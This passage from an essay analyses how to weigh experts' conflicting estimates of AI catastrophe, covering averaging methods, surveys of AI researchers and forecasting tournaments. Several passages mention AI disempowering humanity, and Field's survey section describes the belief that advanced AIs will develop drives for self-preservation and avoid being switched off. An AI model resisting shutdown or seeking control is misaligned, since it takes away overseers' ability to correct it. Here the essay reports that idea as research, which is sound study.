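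A dispute about p(doom) looks more like a dispute about abortion than one about multiplication, because each estimate combines answers to several questions. A safety researcher and a sceptic who each think the other is wrong about most of those questions won't count each other as peers on extinction. Elga allows that someone may become more confident in a view on learning that a person who is consistently wrong about related matters rejects it. If both camps reason this way, each can treat the other's disagreement as evidence for its own view.

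AI experts often fail the other condition too, because academics lack the evidence that company researchers have from unreleased systems. Sharing test results could settle part of the disagreement between the two groups, and would be better than averaging their opinions.

An outsider doesn't have to adopt either camp's low opinion of the other. Elga's rule also covers people who are not peers, and an outsider can adapt it by estimating, before she hears two experts' answers, how likely each is to be right if they disagree. She might give a researcher who has tested a new model a 70% chance of being right about what it can do, and one who hasn't tested it 30%. On extinction, she may have no grounds to favor either expert and so give each 50%.

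### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Averaging can work well when people make different mistakes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, but the average of all the rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

Errors that people share do not cancel. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, none of them tends to guess too high or too low overall, and each one's errors have variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the average correlation between one expert's errors and another's. The error of their average then has variance

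σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As a crowd grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared error as constant, however many experts a group adds.

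One survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. If ρ were 0.2, they would count as 2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.2), or about 5 independent opinions.

| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If one researcher's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 2,778 independent estimates would typically be off by 0.4 points. If the researchers' errors were correlated, with ρ at 0.2, the average would typically be off by about 9 points. A large survey can therefore measure researchers' beliefs precisely and still be a poor guide to what AI will do.

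The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of extinction, because that would take many comparable forecasts with known outcomes. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports correlations from other fields: 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting advertising pages at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't go directly into the formula, because they are correlations between forecasts and the formula uses the correlation between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth.

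Broomell and Budescu attribute the similarity between experts' judgments to shared information and similar training. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. Kelly treats such students much as Goldman treats a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no weight to the guru's opinion.

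AI researchers' opinions aren't fully independent on either side of the debate. Many worried researchers read the same online forums and depend on the same few funders. Sceptics may have learned from the same supervisors, or work for the same company, where they see the same internal results and hold the same shares. Publishing p(doom) figures could make opinions even less independent. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more alike when they can see one another's, and that this can make the crowd less accurate.

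Headcounts mislead most when a field has split into camps. Suppose 900 researchers are sceptical and 100 are worried, errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.5, and errors in different camps are independent. Each camp then provides about as much information as two independent opinions, so the majority deserves almost no extra weight. Broomell and Budescu cite a related result by Hogarth, that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation helps more than choosing individuals for accuracy alone. An economist who knows the subject might therefore improve a panel on AI risk more than another machine learning researcher would.

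### Averaging probabilities

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. An alternative is the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 9 (0.111) and 1 to 999 (0.001). The square root of the product of these odds is about 0.0105, or a probability of about 1.0%. Both methods weight the experts equally, but the arithmetic mean is about five times as high.

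*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, which follows a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek, describes choosing between such rules by listing the conditions a rule must satisfy and checking which rules satisfy them. Some conditions favor one of these two rules, and some favor the other.

The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, her probability should be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, which is 5.05%. The arithmetic mean also adds up correctly across dangers. Suppose one expert gives 10% to catastrophe from misuse and 0.1% to catastrophe from loss of control, and the other gives the reverse. If only one of these can happen, both experts put the total at 10.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% for each danger and 10.1% for the total. The geometric mean of odds is about 1% for each danger, which should make the total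 about 2%, but it gives 10.1% for the total.

The geometric mean of odds suits a reader who thinks both experts are judging the same evidence, and that one is as likely to overstate the odds by some factor as the other is to understate them by that factor. It also handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. Suppose a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by ten, which moves the experts to about 53% and 1%. The geometric mean gives 9.5% whether the reader combines their opinions before or after the discovery. The arithmetic mean gives 35% if she averages first and then adjusts for the discovery, but 27% if the experts adjust first.

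Very small probabilities can make the geometric method unreliable. Yampolskiy's p(doom) is 99% and LeCun's is effectively zero. If "effectively zero" means one in a thousand, the geometric method gives 24%, but if it means one in a million, it gives 1%. An expert who said exactly zero would force the result to zero, whatever everyone else thought. The arithmetic mean stays close to 50% in all three cases, but it can give too much weight to high estimates. In a group of ten, one person who is certain of doom keeps the mean at 10% or more.

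Neither method adds up separate pieces of evidence. Two independent warnings, like those of the engineer and the colleague described earlier, would together raise a reader's estimate from 10% to 74%. But if two people had each heard only one warning, and a different one, both would estimate 36%, and either method of averaging would also give 36%.

For p(doom), the arithmetic mean seems more appropriate, because worried and sceptical experts have different models of how AI will develop, not just different readings of the same model. But the weights matter as much as the choice of mean. A reader who gives the worried expert a 10% chance of being right gets a weighted arithmetic mean of 1.09%, close to the equally weighted geometric mean.

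### Disagreements that an average cannot settle

Elga's argument concerns factual claims, and averaging makes sense only for those. Some disputes about AI risk are about definitions. If one researcher counts only human extinction as doom and says 1%, while another includes any permanent loss of human control and says 10%, they may still agree on how likely each outcome is. Their average, 5.5%, does not estimate the probability of doom under either definition.

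Other disagreements are about values. Two people who both expect a 2% chance of catastrophe may still disagree about whether to delay AI for ten years, because one cares more about future generations and the other about patients whom new medicines might save sooner. They could compromise on a five-year delay, but that would be a bargain rather than an estimate.

People also disagree about who has to prove what. Khlaaf complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who warn of it. Scher says nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, which suggests that its builders should have to show it is safe. Two people could disagree about this even if they agreed on every probability. A legislature can settle the question by deciding what a company must demonstrate before releasing a system, as many countries do for new medicines.

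A reader who meets two conflicting figures should therefore ask what each speaker was estimating before she combines them.

### From disagreement to precaution

Some people argue that disagreement among experts is a reason for precaution. If qualified people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, an outsider can't be confident that it won't. The harm would be enormous and permanent, whereas a company can release a delayed system later. They conclude that society should act before the experts agree.

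The earlier example of two experts shows why the argument has some force. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, as the sceptic estimates, the policy is worth adopting only if it costs less than 0.01% of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the risk is 5.05%, the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, the policy is worth adopting at a cost of up to about 0.5%, around fifty times as much. A reader who can't tell which expert is right therefore has reason to support measures that the sceptic would reject.

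One objection is that the same argument would justify acting on any alarm, since almost every technology has some qualified person who fears it. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. That evidence answered the critics, so their continued disagreement was no longer a good reason to keep the machine off. Worries about AI have more support, including from two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, and nobody has an equally decisive reply to them. But this defence depends on the quality of the experts and their arguments, as well as on the fact that they disagree.

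Precaution also has drawbacks and dangers, and experts disagree about those too. LeCun says the biggest danger is centralized control of AI, and strict licensing could increase that danger by leaving only a few companies in the market. If every disputed danger is a reason for caution, this one is a reason to be cautious about licensing.

Christensen describes a similar problem in medicine. Two doctors have studied the same patient, and each is 65% confident in a different diagnosis. The two illnesses need different treatments, and one doctor's preferred treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for that doctor to prescribe it while admitting that his colleague's opinion is just as reasonable. If they give both opinions equal weight, the treatments look equally likely to save the patient, and the pain counts against the painful one. The disagreement doesn't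 justify doing nothing, since the patient could die.

Expert disagreement about AI risk most strongly supports measures that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as letting outsiders test a system before its release. Justifying a ten-year ban would also require estimates of how much the ban would reduce the risk, what people would lose by waiting, and whether other countries would comply.

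## Surveys of AI researchers

Someone who doesn't want to rely on a few famous names can look at what AI researchers in general think. Several organizations have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and journalists and campaigners quote the results as the view of "the experts". But there is no register of AI experts to sample from, so each organization makes its own rule about whom to invite. That rule and the wording of the questions both affect the results.

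### Who gets an invitation

The most quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run its survey four times since 2016, inviting people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues. It received 2,052 replies and then removed the people it had invited by mistake.

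Under this rule, someone with one accepted paper on image compression counts as an expert on extinction risk, but an OpenAI engineer who publishes nothing does not. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group of researchers, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team, at University College London (UCL), started from 43,325 AI papers in an online repository, identified 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them at random. They analysed 4,260 responses, more than any AI Impacts survey has had.

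*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 people, defines experts more narrowly, by their knowledge, experience or research "related to identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". Someone who has built AI systems for twenty years without studying their harms might not qualify, and people who think the harms are exaggerated are unlikely to have made a career of studying them. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who enter a field or a sample already differ from those who don't.

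*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before the event began, an audience at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their answers averaged 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The new wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

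O'Donovan and colleagues also describe two smaller surveys from 2025. The Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, had 475 respondents. More recently, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

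| Survey | Sample | Fieldwork | Response rate | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, fourth | 1,580 authors at six leading venues | December 2024 | 10% | The same | Median 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
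| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | Published 2025 | About 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Delphi study | 272 specialists in AI risk | Late 2025 | 20% where tracked | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks | 10% or more for 18 risks |
| Pew | 1,013 "AI experts" | Published 2025 | — | Effect of AI on the United States over 20 years | 56% expected a positive effect |
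| AAAI | 475 respondents | Published 2025 | — | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | — | When will AGI arrive? | 22.3% said it already exists |

Most of the people these organizations invited never replied. UCL's 7.6% response rate includes people who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the third AI Impacts survey, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the questionnaire. AI Impacts had looked for this kind of bias, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is only partly reassuring, because AI Impacts could only compare groups using information it had about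 everyone on its list, which didn't include whether they were worried about AI.

In the fourth survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, about 34% of those invited would hold it. If they were five times as likely to reply, about 17% would. So "half of AI researchers" may well be wrong, but the concern would be a fringe opinion only if the response bias were very strong.

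### What the percentages refer to

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

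By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. If a couple of dozen of them had said 5% instead, the median would have stayed below 10%.

People who cite the surveys in public often change the question as well. Scher told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so readers can infer little from the median about the chance of extinction alone.

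The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe included much smaller events. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the findings, lists more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. On the Clark Center Forum's figure, $100 billion is an eighth of this year's investment boom in AI, so one month of stock market losses could meet the financial threshold. The panel's average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are. With cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 5% for all 24. These estimates cover different events and a different period from AI Impacts' estimates, although the numbers look similar. They are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

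Asking language models for a second opinion adds little to surveys of experts. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and arrived at the 10% in his title. He warns that the answers are not independent judgments, because the models' training data probably included published expert surveys.

### Every task and every job

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, so rewording can't explain the shift in those years. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains much of it.

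AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. The 50% date for that was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, which is 69 and 56 years later than the dates for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers can't account for the gap, because the question is about what machines could do.

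Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. Perhaps researchers think of programming and exam questions when they read "every task", but of nurses and plumbers when they read "all occupations". This looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Even the smaller gap, 56 years, is more than four times the biggest shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence from one survey to the next, which was 12 years. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast should also quote 2098, because the researchers gave both.

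Survey answers depend just as much on how AGI is defined. The Cybernews survey defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of its respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. That definition sets a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. AI had also improved a great deal between December 2024, when AI Impacts' respondents answered, and the Cybernews survey.

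The AAAI result is dated for the same reason. Three quarters of respondents to that survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In Cybernews's October 2026 survey, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Opinion may have changed, but the samples differ and one of them is tiny. Neither result implies that AGI is far away, since a researcher can think a breakthrough is necessary and expect one next year.

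### Naming a worry and giving it a probability

The most quoted result from UCL's survey seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 researchers wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote "Our survey suggests not" in answer to the title question of a popular article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

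The survey asked researchers what worries them most, which doesn't show how likely they think the other risks are. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, though nearly all of them insure against it. Similarly, a researcher might think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and 10% likely to end in catastrophe, but name misinformation because it is already happening.

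Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Even so, half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%.

UCL's 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total is probably lower because one answer could fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine related categories when they wrote about harmful or careless use, and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one kind. If they had done the same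 for loss of control, the figure would be higher than 3.4% but still well below the one for misuse.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still have these fears. In UCL's survey, 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. AI Impacts found in 2023 that 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

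Researchers' fears about AI also do not lead them to agree on one policy. In 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

### Whether to ask for predictions at all

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question in its survey. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a probability conceals how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also complain that respondents could not describe the risk differently or raise another concern. They point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

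The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and a third group said that people know too little to make an estimate. A median of the estimates would leave out this third group.

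Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She explains that everyone who completed the survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that AI Impacts used four wordings in all. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on one oddly phrased question. One wording set a limit of a hundred years, and Grace notes that a 5% chance within that time implies at least 5% over all time.

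Her reply addresses a different complaint from UCL's. It shows that researchers give roughly the same answer to several similar questions about extinction, but they could do that without a good basis for the answer. The gap between 2042 and 2098 also shows that their answers aren't always consistent. The median therefore deserves little weight as a forecast, and given the earlier point about correlated errors, a larger sample would hardly improve it.

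But the surveys also record what researchers believe, and the probabilities are useful for that purpose. AI Impacts' results can show a legislator that some AI researchers, not only outsiders, take extinction seriously, even if researchers are poor at predicting the future. UCL's open question can't settle whether they do, but it is better at revealing concerns that a questionnaire's designers hadn't thought of. For example, 5.1% of its respondents were most worried about hype.

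Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts studies the future of AI and asked researchers to predict it. O'Donovan and his colleagues, who work in a department that studies science and society, want more public dialogue about AI and interpret their results as support for it.

### Whether knowledge produces concern

Field ran a much smaller survey to try to explain why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

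The beliefs of respondents in Field's survey formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who see AI as a tool want AGI built sooner than the other group does. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

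These clusters are loose tendencies. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For 63%, the term "instrumental convergence" was either new or familiar only as a name. It is the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because those help with almost any goal. (Field writes in his abstract that just 21% had heard of the term, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Some respondents may hold the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means.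 And 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that humans can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

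Field suggests, based on these results, that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But the results are equally consistent with people reading about AI because they were already worried about it. Most of his safety researchers, for example, came from the fellowship programme and had presumably become concerned before they applied.

The sample also included very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of it, or about ten people if that is a share of all 111. Every average that Field gives for this group is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Similarly, the industry averages are whole numbers of fourteenths, so they are consistent with fourteen people.

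| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Humans can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

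The safety researchers differed from everyone else in their level of concern, and they also knew the safety concepts best. A few such people can produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. If knowledge produces concern, the correlation should also appear among academics alone, but Field reports it only for the whole sample.

Sceptics could also reverse Field's argument and say that fear comes from not understanding how the systems work, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. But that conclusion would be no better supported than his.

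Field also ran an experiment, which could in principle separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Two were about advanced AI: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, and the fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. If learning the arguments causes concern, people who read Russell should have become more worried than people who read the WIRED article.

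Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text. Only a large effect would have shown up in groups of that size. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a full course on AI safety and ask for their views some months later.

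### Company researchers and academics

If money biased researchers' opinions, people who work for companies should be less worried about AI than academics. The UCL survey has the best data on this, since 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organizations and 23% in industry or government. Respondents at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and none named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Both results fit the prediction. But people at firms were also more likely to worry most about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and a company with something to sell gains little from either worry.

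Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to other questions. Similar shares agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks. 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. Tech Brew (2025) had contrasted the two groups on this subject, reporting that academics sided with the public, but O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) report that the difference between the sectors was not significant.

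Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than his academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 versus 3.27). The industry group had fourteen people, so the gap could easily be chance. The industry group was more cautious than the academics on the question of turning off an AI that misbehaves.

None of these surveys provides much evidence about the views of researchers at frontier AI companies, who have the closest view of the technology. Most company researchers work elsewhere, and the surveys either miss those at frontier companies or mix them with everyone else in industry. If researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are much more or much less worried than their academic colleagues, these data would not show it.

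The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that people who work most closely with a technology are less sure about it than those one step away, a pattern he calls the "certainty trough". Those closest to it know how much guesswork went into it, while people one step removed see only the finished results. O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports a version of this, that "distance lends enchantment", because they found more variety among researchers than public debate suggests.

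Researchers who disagree with one another may each be sure of their own opinion, though, and the UCL team didn't measure how sure they were. An earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, is better evidence of uncertainty. It classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. But MacKenzie's theory is about people one step away, such as managers and investors, and neither survey singles them out.

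It is also hard to say who is one step away from AI, because the description fits a chief executive who no longer trains models, a professor who has never seen an unreleased system, and a philosopher who writes about superhuman machines. The theory gives some reason to discount confident statements from all of them, whichever side they take. It predicts less well for researchers at the centre of the field. LeCun has done the research himself for decades and still puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

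## Forecasting tournaments and graded predictions

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began to collect predictions that events could prove right or wrong, and his later forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run the largest tests of forecasts about AI risk. Goldman thought a track record might be a non-expert's best evidence about an expert, and tournaments are the most systematic way to get one.

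### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability p that someone gave and the outcome o:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score was (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had succeeded, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

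Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 10% likely. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, where lower is better. If she says 0% to look bold, it is 0.1. In general, saying q when she believes p adds (p − q)² to her expected score, which is zero only when q equals p.

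One bad score proves little, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries. Over many questions, a good forecaster should be calibrated, meaning that events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if half the events on a list happen, someone who says 50% every time is calibrated but scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% or 10%, and is on the right side nine times in ten, is also calibrated and gets a better score of 0.09.

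### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts alone, then compared their numbers and arguments in teams. FRI paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. For events after 2030, which nobody could grade in time, it rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

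The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

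The hope behind the tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce an agreed estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups did not reach one, and that neither materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The gap between their long-run and short-run forecasts fits another explanation equally well, since someone who thinks that only far more capable systems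 will be dangerous should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Participants argued mostly in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI for longer than most people, so the experts' 3% may be higher than a random sample of AI researchers would have given.

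In a separate survey of the public, FRI found a large framing effect. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when FRI asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker framing effect could matter, because the gap between 3% and 0.38% is far smaller than the shift in the public survey.

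Very few people answered some of the questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with FRI, reports that only five AI experts forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about superhuman AI, would affirm that AGI exists. Their median forecast was a 9% chance by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050. The medians for about thirty superforecasters were 1% and 20.5%.

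### Who was right in the short run

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Besides the Olympiad question, three questions were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts), which are standard sets of test problems. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, and the Brier score calculated by treating each result as a yes-or-no question.

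| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

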